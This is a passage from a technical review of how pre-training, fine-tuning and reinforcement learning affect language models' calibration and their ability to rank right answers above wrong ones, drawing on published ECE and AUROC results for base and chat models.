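*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* turns this observation into a theorem. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rule of the form "whenever confidence is 70%, make the favoured answer less likely" would reduce its log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that base models are calibrated by also assuming that pre-training makes every such improvement the model could easily learn. They call this assumption plausible but do not fully prove it. A model can easily learn the correction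 only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up giving each answer.

They tested the explanation on open questions in trivia and mathematics, in more than 650 evaluations of models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Base models that answered at once, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they were poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts for a model that cannot predict its final answer in advance. They were underconfident because, on school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others.

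The theorem covers only calibration, but log loss is a proper score, so it also rewards discrimination. Replacing log loss with another training objective therefore removes its incentive for both properties.

Fine-tuning on example answers still uses log loss, but on a different and much smaller body of text, so any calibration it produces may not carry over to other questions. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation use other objectives. The preprint of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues, attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, while the 2026 conference version refers to instruction tuning in general. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, but it does not rule it out.

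### Maximising reward

The last column of the table shows why reward alone leads to overconfidence. Average reward rises with confidence and reaches its maximum of 0.6 when the model always gives the favoured option. The objective has no penalty for being certain and wrong in the other 40% of cases.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one whole response earns the highest reward, the best policy puts all probability on it. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response.

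Training also tends to raise the probability of outcomes that are already probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the size of the update to each outcome, which is proportional to the outcome's current probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two outcomes have the same advantage but probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the first receives the larger update, which widens its lead and makes the next update more unequal. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds a similar effect in reasoning problems. Correct responses that were more probable under the base model are more likely to be reinforced, and they gain more probability when they are.

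In practice, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The objective is

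$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

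Substituting it gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for language-model agents.

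The training adds $r(y)/\beta$ to each option's logit, so its effect on the ranking of answers depends entirely on how the reward varies.

### Rewards that sharpen and rewards that reorder

Suppose the reward is a constant $c$ times the logarithm of the starting model's own probability. Then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi_0(y)^{c/\beta}$, and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + c/\beta}$$

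This is pure sharpening, with a power of $1 + c/\beta$. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studied this reward with $c = 1$ as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback. In that case, a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1 squares the probabilities, and a strength of 0.1 raises them to the eleventh power.

Sharpening can improve the answers a model samples at random. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a gap $\delta$ between the average log-probability of a model's correct responses to a prompt and that of its incorrect ones. Differentiating the power formula shows that the chance $P$ of a correct response changes at the rate $P(1-P)\delta$ as the power increases. More sharpening therefore raises $P$ while the gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative. Huang and colleagues found that correct solutions to competition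 mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones under a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses was often more accurate than building a response from the most probable token at each step.

Real rewards come from people or from checks of correctness, but human preferences seem to contain something close to the sharpening reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a "typicality bias" in preference data, meaning that annotators systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If the reward is quality plus $c$ times the base log-probability, the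 optimum raises the base probabilities to the power $1 + c/\beta$ and then adjusts them for quality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias would narrow a model's output even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation.

This is good evidence that post-training includes some sharpening, but it concerns whole responses such as jokes and stories. Sharpening whole responses can change the ranking of answers, which sharpening the answer probabilities themselves would not do. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time, always in the same words, and another 60% of the time, in three equally likely wordings. Squaring the response probabilities gives 0.16 to the first answer and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 to the second, so the model now prefers the first. This can't happen with lettered questions, where each answer is a single token.

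A reward for correctness can also preserve the ranking without being a pure power. Consider a calibrated base model on two-option questions, and assume that training can adjust its confidence only according to its existing level. Answers with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$, so the favoured option earns an average of $p$ and the other earns $1 - p$. The log-odds rise by the difference, divided by the penalty strength:

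$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p - 1}{\beta}$$

The right-hand side always increases with $p$, so the ranking of answers stays the same. With $\beta = 0.2$, confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.80 and 0.998. The model is overconfident at both levels, but AUROC is unchanged. This is the most favourable case for the recoverability argument, and it depends on the reward following the base model's accuracy.

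If the reward varies between questions for other reasons, the ranking can change even with two options. For example, suppose two answers have base confidences of 0.6 and 0.7. Training adds 2 to the log-odds of the first and 1 to those of the second, perhaps because annotators have stronger preferences in the first answer's subject. The confidences become 0.92 and 0.86, so the less reliable answer ranks higher.

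Such changes can also destroy information. If training adds 2 to the log-odds of answers with confidence 0.6 and 1 to those with confidence 0.8, both groups end up at about 0.92, and confidence no longer distinguishes them, as in chat model B.

Unequal rewards can also improve the ranking. If reinforcement learning trains a model to recognise the kinds of question it usually gets right, the training raises the log-odds of right answers more than those of wrong ones, and AUROC rises. The formula for the optimum therefore allows the ranking to improve, stay the same or get worse.

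Training may also fail to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which each output is either valid or invalid. The ideal result is the base model restricted to valid outputs, which keeps their original ranking. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to produce a single valid output every time. The paper predicts that, in that case, a weak KL penalty will push training towards a few outputs and the model will lose the base model's ranking of the others. This prediction is qualitative, but it means the formula for $\pi^*$ cannot guarantee what happens in a trained model.

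One pattern in trained models does look like sharpening. *Know When You're Wrong* asked chat models whether their own answers were correct and took the probability of "yes" as confidence. Confidence clustered near zero and near one. On trivia questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model had confidence below 0.1 for 25% of its answers and between 0.1 and 0.9 for fewer than 6%. Multiplying log-odds by a large number would produce these two clusters, whereas adding a positive constant would raise confidence in every answer. But the study did not compare the model with its base version, so it cannot show that the order within the clusters stayed the same.

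### Training experiments on Llama models

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reported an early series of experiments on which part of post-training raises confidence. On seven tasks, it compared base models from the first two Llama generations with chat models made from them. Every chat model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model.

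They then tested 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU at successive stages of post-training. Confidence rose at every stage, both in fine-tuning on examples and in training on preferences, whether or not accuracy improved.

He and colleagues explain the result by separating two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure which option is right, and it may be unsure whether to begin its response with a letter at all. The probability of a letter is the product of the two:

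$$P(\text{letter C}) = P(\text{C} \mid \text{starts with a letter}) \times P(\text{starts with a letter})$$

If a model gives C 80% probability among the letters but has only a 50% chance of starting its answer with a letter, its measured confidence in C is 40%. Without solved examples in the prompt, base models were often underconfident for this reason, and chat models had a lower ECE on some tasks. This supports the earlier explanation for why three chat models became better calibrated at intent classification. With five solved examples, the base models adopted the expected format and were well calibrated.

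Post-training should be able to teach the answer format without affecting confidence in the answers. To test this, He and colleagues used prompts in which the answer starts with an opening bracket, as in "(C)". They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama base model to judge whether two questions were duplicates. They trained one version on only the bracket, another on only the letter, and a third on both, then tested all three on MMLU.

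The version trained on the bracket alone had accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model given five examples. The other two versions became overconfident. This suggests that the damage to calibration came from learning which answer to give rather than from learning the required format. The experiment used one model and a narrow training task, and it did not fully separate the two kinds of learning, since training on either token changed the probability of the other. He et al. present the experiment as a proof of concept for multiple-choice questions.

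Fine-tuning may make a model overconfident because it covers a small set of examples on which the model can become both certain and correct. That certainty then carries over to unfamiliar questions, where the model is less often correct. This seems more likely than the proposed theoretical explanation, which is that each example presents one answer as certainly right and so pushes the model towards certainty. That cannot be the whole cause, because pre-training text also contains just one continuation at each point, yet base models are calibrated.

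Later results for fine-tuning on examples are more mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after this kind of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can make a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

He and colleagues found that training on answers raises confidence, but they measured only ECE, not AUROC, so their experiments don't show whether the training preserves the ranking of answers. ECE is a poor guide to ranking. When *Know When You're Wrong* applied preference optimisation to its Qwen3 chat model, average ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.117, but AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785.

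## Whether chat models' probabilities separate right from wrong answers

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tests whether chat models have higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The 2025 version covers 15 models, 13 of which anyone can download. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. All 15 are now several generations old.

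### Finding the confidence in a chat model's answer

Plaut and colleagues used MMLU and four other sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and WinoGrande involves working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They used all 2,590 questions from ARC-Challenge, all 817 from TruthfulQA and a random 6,000 from each of the other three. Every model answered every question under two phrasings of the prompt, which produced 642,210 responses in all. Neither phrasing included solved examples, and both included an instruction to reply with only a letter and a full stop.

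A chat model told to begin with an option letter and a full stop may instead begin with "The answer is", and the probability of its first token then does not measure its confidence in the answer. Plaut and colleagues searched each response for the first option letter followed by a full stop and used the probability the model had given to that letter. If the search failed, they looked for a letter alone. About 87% of responses began in the requested format, and 92% contained it somewhere. They counted the 0.4% of responses with no usable letter as wrong answers with zero confidence, which raises AUROC very slightly.

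The answer letter's probability came from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so other tokens could lower it. The researchers also recorded its logit to see whether it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability did.

The 15-model study ran its downloadable models with weights compressed to four bits to save memory. This probably had little effect on the results. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that compression mostly caused small changes in calibration, in no consistent direction. It cites changes of up to about 0.04 in larger models, and most calibration errors in the 15-model study are several times as large.

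### Accuracy, calibration and ranking in 15 models

The calibration error in the table is an ECE with ten bins that each hold the same number of answers. All values are averages over the five data sets and both phrasings.

| Chat model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, probability | AUROC, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.322 | 0.569 | 0.557 |
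| Falcon 40B | 43.8% | 0.151 | 0.593 | 0.548 |
| Yi 6B | 53.0% | 0.195 | 0.666 | 0.605 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5% | 0.225 | 0.713 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.125 | 0.727 | 0.671 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.298 | 0.602 | 0.612 |
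| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.115 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 | – |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, giving probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers that were right only about 60% of the time. But GPT-4o must have been underconfident on some questions, because its calibration error is larger than its error rate of 13.4%, and overconfidence alone cannot produce that.

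More accurate models generally had a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.81. Calibration error had no detectable relationship with accuracy (r = −0.07, p = 0.81), and its correlation with AUROC, calculated from the table, is −0.19. From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, calibration error fell by about half at 8 billion parameters and by more than half at 70 billion, while AUROC rose by less than two points at each size. Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of the 15 models but also the lowest AUROC.

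Plaut and colleagues calculated AUROC within each data set before averaging, so differences in difficulty between the sets cannot inflate the average, although differences between MMLU's subjects still can. They then tested whether each AUROC was above 0.5, using a strict threshold because they ran many tests. The result was significant in 233 of 280 cases, and in 197 of 200 without the Falcon and Llama 2 models. With thousands of questions, however, even an AUROC only slightly above 0.5 is significant. Llama 2 70B's results on WinoGrande were significant under both phrasings, with an average AUROC of 0.555.

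Some of the correlation between accuracy and AUROC would appear even if better models were no better at judging their answers. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, with high confidence in every answer it knows and the same lower confidence in every guess. Its lucky guesses then look exactly like its unlucky ones. If each question has $m$ options and the model's accuracy is $a$,

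$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1 - a}{2a(m - 1)}$$

If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among four options, and is always more confident when it knows, its AUROC would be 0.60 at an accuracy of 29.4%, Falcon 7B's average, and 0.97 at GPT-4o's 86.6%. A weak model gets a poor AUROC largely because so many of its right answers are guesses.

The same calculation helps to explain the poor results on WinoGrande, where the average AUROC was 0.579. Plaut and colleagues suspect the questions' deliberately tricky wording, noting that accuracy was similar to that on other datasets. But WinoGrande has two options per question, so its average accuracy of 59.3% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. HellaSwag has four options, so a similar accuracy of 58.3% reflects much more knowledge. The calculation gives an AUROC of 0.66 for WinoGrande and 0.88 for HellaSwag, whose actual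 average was 0.678. More capable models ranked their WinoGrande answers reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.783 for GPT-4o.

Guessing cannot account for the differences between models of similar accuracy. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were both right about 67% of the time, but their AUROCs were 0.597 and 0.756. SOLAR's logits separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than its probabilities did, by almost six points, whereas probabilities did better in 10 of the 13 models with both figures. Rounding probabilities near 100% might have erased part of SOLAR's ranking of its answers. But the two measures would differ even without rounding, because the probability of a letter also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

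The main findings held for both prompt phrasings, which gave similar results. Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered AUROC slightly, but it still correlated with accuracy. Plaut and colleagues also tried multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, as Ganesh and colleagues did for intent classification. The models were then underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others, but the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.83, almost the same as before.

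### Using the ranking to abstain

To find out whether the ranking had any practical value, Plaut and colleagues let each model abstain when its confidence was below a threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost $c$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1 - p)$ points on average, so it is worth answering only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

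The break-even probability is 1/2 when $c = 1$ and 2/3 when $c = 2$. A developer could use those values as thresholds for a calibrated model. For an overconfident model, the right threshold is higher and unknown, so the researchers chose the one that scored best on 20 random questions with known answers.

The table gives points per 100 questions for some of the models with $c = 2$.

| Chat model | Score, always answering | Score with abstention | Share of questions abstained on |
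|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −111.8 | −5.7 | 89.9% |
| Mistral 7B | −31.0 | −5.0 | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.5 | 18.0 | 58.2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 1.3 | 4.7 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.5 | 52.0 | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% |

All 15 models improved, but the largest gains are misleading. A model that never answers scores zero, and Falcon 7B still scored less than that. Eleven of the 15 models did better than they would have by either always answering or never answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most over the better of those two policies, about 25 points. The gains were smaller when wrong answers lost only one point, and SOLAR and Llama 3.0 70B gained nothing in that case.

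Twenty questions were too few to choose a good threshold for GPT-4o, because it would typically get only two or three of them wrong. Its gain was 1.5 points with a threshold chosen from 20 questions and about 6 points with one chosen from half of all the questions, so its ranking was good enough to support a better policy than the small sample produced.

Even a model that ranks its answers well by these standards loses many right answers when it abstains to reduce errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation of a model with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss fell below 5% only when AUROC was at least 0.95, and none of the 15 chat models averaged more than 0.842.

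### Distorted or erased

Kadavath and colleagues had found that large base models were well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues compare their own results with this finding and conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty but does not erase it. This is essentially the second premise of the recoverability argument.

The experiments by Plaut and colleagues show that fine-tuning did not completely erase the ability of most models' probabilities to separate right from wrong answers, because AUROC would then have been 0.5. Fine-tuning could still have removed much of that ability. Plaut and colleagues excluded base models because many did not answer consistently in the required format, and they acknowledge that the study therefore cannot determine the effect of fine-tuning. The earlier work does not fill this gap, because it tested a different family of models and measured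 calibration but not how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The study shows that many chat models' probabilities rank their answers usefully, but not how post-training changed that ranking. SOLAR's AUROC is 0.597, so if its base model scored 0.60 on the same questions, post-training preserved a poor ranking. If the base model scored 0.75, post-training removed more than half of its advantage over chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's higher AUROC of 0.756 is just as ambiguous, because its base model could have scored higher or lower.

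### Later results

More recent studies have also found good ranking alongside poor calibration. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions about medical images and compared several measures of their confidence. The probability of the answer label was among the best measures for separating right from wrong answers in 11 of the models, but among the worst calibrated in several of them. GPT-4.1-Mini, an OpenAI chat model, had a competitive AUROC, but its ECE was above 0.39 for every measure. The researchers suggest that its post-training may be the cause, but this is a guess without the base model for comparison.

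*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent et al., October 2026) tested chat models alongside decision models, a newer kind of system. A decision model receives a case description and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. All the systems received 52 difficult diagnostic cases, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. The researchers used the decision models' probabilities directly but had to ask the chat models to state theirs, so the table mixes two signals of confidence.

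| System | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Returned directly | 40.4% | 0.331 | 0.811 (0.679–0.922) |
| Clef | Returned directly | 59.6% | 0.066 | 0.800 (0.668–0.899) |
| Jev 1.13 | Returned directly | 50.0% | 0.174 | 0.737 (0.598–0.859) |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | Returned directly | 63.5% | 0.113 | 0.876 (0.773–0.959) |
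| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | Stated | 76.9% | 0.074 | 0.872 (0.749–0.957) |
| Gemma 4 12B | Stated | 40.4% | 0.313 | 0.620 (0.458–0.786) |
| Qwen3 8B | Stated | 30.8% | 0.301 | 0.570 (0.392–0.745) |

Microsoft-Decision-1 and Clef had almost the same AUROC, but the Microsoft model's ECE was five times as high. Its average confidence was 73%, but it was right in only 40% of cases. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 90% would have got 11 right out of 15 from Microsoft-Decision-1 and five out of five from Clef. The Microsoft result shows that a post-trained model can rank answers well and still be severely overconfident, but both systems are fine-tuned versions of Qwen models and neither is a chat model. With only 52 cases, the intervals are too wide to establish that the two systems rank answers equally well.

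Better calibration does not necessarily help users choose which answers to accept. Madrid-García and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, *Jev in Medicine* (2026), Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, but users could not accept more of its answers at a given level of accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Confidence stated in words had an ECE of 0.036, while a signal based on the models' behaviour had a slightly higher ECE of 0.043 but more than twice the resolution. This comparison is rough because the two ECEs come from different sets of questions.

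### Measuring AUROC when errors are rare

The rheumatology study also included 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and English. GPT-6 Sol got one wrong in each language and GPT-6 Luna got four wrong. Madrid-García and colleagues did not report an AUROC for either model, because they required at least five right and five wrong answers.

The precision of AUROC depends mainly on the number of wrong answers, even when there are many right ones. AUROC is the average, across wrong answers, of the share of right answers that have higher confidence. If these shares have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over four errors has a standard error of about 0.10. Reducing that to 0.02 takes 100 errors, and a model that gets one question in 172 wrong would need to answer about 17,200 questions to make that many.

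An AUROC for GPT-6 Sol would mean little because it would depend on a single error. With medium reasoning, the model gave a probability of at least 90% to 170 answers, all of them right, and a lower probability to one right answer and the wrong one. Its AUROC would therefore be at least 0.994. But the error was on a question from 2011–2012 about the best way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer is physical activity, while GPT-6 Sol and several other systems chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs. The researchers think the official answer may no longer reflect current practice. If the examiners changed it to bisphosphonates, GPT-6 Sol would have no errors and its AUROC would be undefined.

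Mistakes in the answer key distort measured AUROC more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent errors. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.90, but half of its apparent errors are right answers that the key marks as wrong. If those answers have the same spread of confidence as its other right answers, the model will rank them below the others only half the time, and the measured AUROC will fall to about 0.70.

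Larger or harder tests make AUROC easier to estimate because they produce more errors. GPT-4o was right on 96.3% of ARC-Challenge questions in the 15-model study, but with 2,590 questions it still made about 96 errors under each phrasing, and its AUROC was 0.884. Madrid-García and colleagues could estimate AUROC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the diagnostic cases because the questions were hard enough that the models made 12 and 19 errors, respectively. Comparing a base model with its chat version requires enough errors from both, so a benchmark that the chat model has almost mastered cannot show whether post-training damaged its ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

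## Base and chat versions of the same model compared

To learn whether chat training changed a model's ranking of its answers, researchers have to compare the chat model with its base model. This comparison is difficult because chat training changes the model's answers as well as its confidence, so the two AUROCs are computed on different sets of right and wrong answers.

### How better answers can lower AUROC

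In the 100-question example, the base model got 20 answers wrong at a confidence of 0.6 and 5 wrong at 0.9, and its AUROC was 0.70. Suppose chat training corrects 10 of the 20 low-confidence errors and keeps the confidences in the same order. The chat model then has 40 right and 10 wrong answers in the low-confidence group, and still has 45 right and 5 wrong in the high-confidence group. Pairing each of its 85 right answers with each of its 15 wrong answers makes 1,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 450 pairs, the two are tied in 625, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 200. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.60.

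The model still sorts the questions into the same two groups, so it has lost no information. The more confident group is as accurate as before, and the less confident group is more accurate. AUROC fell because the training corrected errors in the less confident group, which narrowed the accuracy gap from 30 percentage points to 10. If the training had corrected the five high-confidence errors instead, AUROC would have risen to 0.81, again with no change in the order of confidence.

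A change in accuracy can therefore move AUROC by as much as the damage that researchers are looking for.

### Fairer ways to compare a pair

One solution is to have both models score the same fixed list of answers. The right and wrong answers are then identical for both, and only the ranking can differ. But the source of the answers can bias the comparison. If the chat model wrote them, the base model tends to give a low probability to those where it would have answered differently, and disagreement between two models is often a sign of error. The base model could then rank the answers better than the chat model does, even if chat training had not harmed discrimination. Using the base model's answers would give the chat model the same advantage. Using statements written by neither model avoids the problem, but it no longer tests a model's confidence in its own answers.

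Researchers can also keep only the questions on which the two models give the same answer. In the example, the models agree on 90 questions, and both have an AUROC of 0.63 on those, which correctly shows no loss. The ten discarded questions were all in the low-confidence group. Real models probably also change their answers mostly where they were unsure, so this design leaves out many of the questions where a good ranking would be most useful.

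Reporting risk and coverage alongside AUROC shows whether users are better or worse off. In the example, AUGRC, which combines accuracy and AUROC, improves from 0.0875 to 0.0625 even though AUROC falls. However, a large gain in accuracy can improve AUGRC enough to hide a worse ranking. Comparing error rates among each model's most confident answers is more revealing, because a model that has become more accurate overall should not make more errors there.

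### Judging true and false statements

Srey and colleagues tested 12 matched pairs of base and chat models, which can be compared directly because every model scored the same statements. The models came from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The statements covered animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts, with about 6,000 in each of eight languages.

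The table gives average AUROC for four ways of obtaining confidence. The first is the probability of "true" when the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. The second divides that probability by the combined probability of "true" and "false". The third compares how probable the statement is under factual and non-factual prompts. The fourth makes a similar comparison but keeps only the verdict.

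| Source of confidence | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Base, with template | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.655 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.542 |
| Share of "true" against "false" | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.650 | 0.550 |
| Factual against non-factual prompt | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.652 |
| Verdict only | 0.635 | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.580 |

With the plain prompt, the chat models had a lower average AUROC than the base models on all four measures. The accuracy problem cannot explain this, because the right and wrong statements were the same for both. The size of the drop depended heavily on the measure. On the second measure, the base models scored 0.282 above chance (0.5), and the chat models kept 89% of that margin. They kept about three quarters of the margin on the third and fourth measures and only half on the first.

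The large loss on the first measure is probably due mostly to format. A chat model can begin its reply with something other than "true" or "false", and the probability it assigns to those other openings can vary from one statement to the next. Dividing by the combined probability of "true" and "false" removes that variation. *Know When You're Wrong* found a similar effect in the Gemma 3 4B chat model, whose average AUROC over seven tasks rose from 0.538 to 0.748 when the researchers divided the probability of its answer by the total probability of all valid answers.

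The second measure also tests the sharpening premise. It has only two options, and sharpening two probabilities never changes the ranking of the statements. Sharpening alone would have left AUROC at 0.782, apart from rounding, so the fall to 0.751 suggests that chat training also reordered some of the statements. This evidence is modest, because the fall of 0.032 is less than three times the standard error of either figure. The fall on the third measure is about four times the standard error. Both falls also appeared in the seven languages other than English, whether the prompt was in English or in the language of the statement.

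The chat template affected AUROC much more than chat training did. It lowered the chat models' AUROC from 0.751 to 0.550, and it lowered the base models' by 0.132 even though they had received no chat training. Without the template, the chat models kept most of the base models' advantage over chance. Someone who compared only base models with a plain prompt and chat models in their template would wrongly conclude that chat training had removed 82% of that advantage.

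The wording of the question may explain why the template weakened the signal so much. The prompt offered "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ended with "Answer:". In a template, the model starts a new turn after that word and may begin with a letter or a full sentence instead of "true" or "false". The chat format does not always weaken this kind of signal. *Know When You're Wrong* asked a Qwen3 chat model whether its own answer was correct, told it to reply only with "yes" or "no", and found an average AUROC of 0.82 over three tasks.

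These results are averages over the 12 pairs, so chat training could have improved the ranking in some of them. The averages also include Hindi and Thai, in which most of the measures were not far above chance, and this may make the average loss smaller than the loss in English. More fundamentally, the models judged supplied statements rather than their own answers, and a model that has become slightly worse at this may still rank its own answers as well as before.

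### Answers scored by both models

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a model's confidence in its own answers. The method was designed to correct overconfidence, but it also allows a comparison of matched base and chat models. A chat model answered each question in its own words, and its base model then processed the same question and answer. Each model's confidence was the average probability it assigned to the tokens in the answer.

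Their main results are ECE and Brier scores, which still allow an indirect comparison of ranking. Both models score the same answers, so the uncertainty part of the Brier score is identical. If both also have low calibration error, any difference in their Brier scores comes mostly from resolution, which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The chat model's confidence has to be corrected first, and Tan and colleagues did this with a single temperature fitted to questions with known answers. The table gives their results on TriviaQA.

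| Chat model | Brier score, chat model's confidence | Brier score after temperature scaling | Brier score, base model's confidence | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE, base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.312 | 0.185 | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

For Llama and Olmo, the chat model's corrected confidence was as good as the base model's, even though the base model had the advantage of being a second opinion. This is good evidence that chat training preserved most of the useful ranking on these questions, though a direct comparison of AUROC would be stronger evidence. The result for Qwen is less clear because considerable calibration error remained in both cases. The base model scored slightly better despite its higher ECE, which suggests that it ranked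 the answers better.

The base models did clearly better on MMLU. Tan and colleagues rescaled the chat models' probabilities in two ways. The better method gave Brier scores of 0.180 for Llama, 0.190 for Olmo and 0.162 for Qwen, compared with 0.147, 0.172 and 0.147 for the base models' confidence in the same answers. Calibration errors were too small to account for most of the difference, so the base models' confidence must have had higher resolution.

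Chat training may have removed some information here, but a second opinion from the base model is also especially useful on multiple-choice questions. If the base model prefers B and the chat model chose C, the base model must give C a probability below one half. In a written answer, the two models can disagree about one important word and agree about all the others, so averaging over the tokens hides most of the disagreement. Comparing the models only on questions where they choose the same letter would help separate the two explanations.

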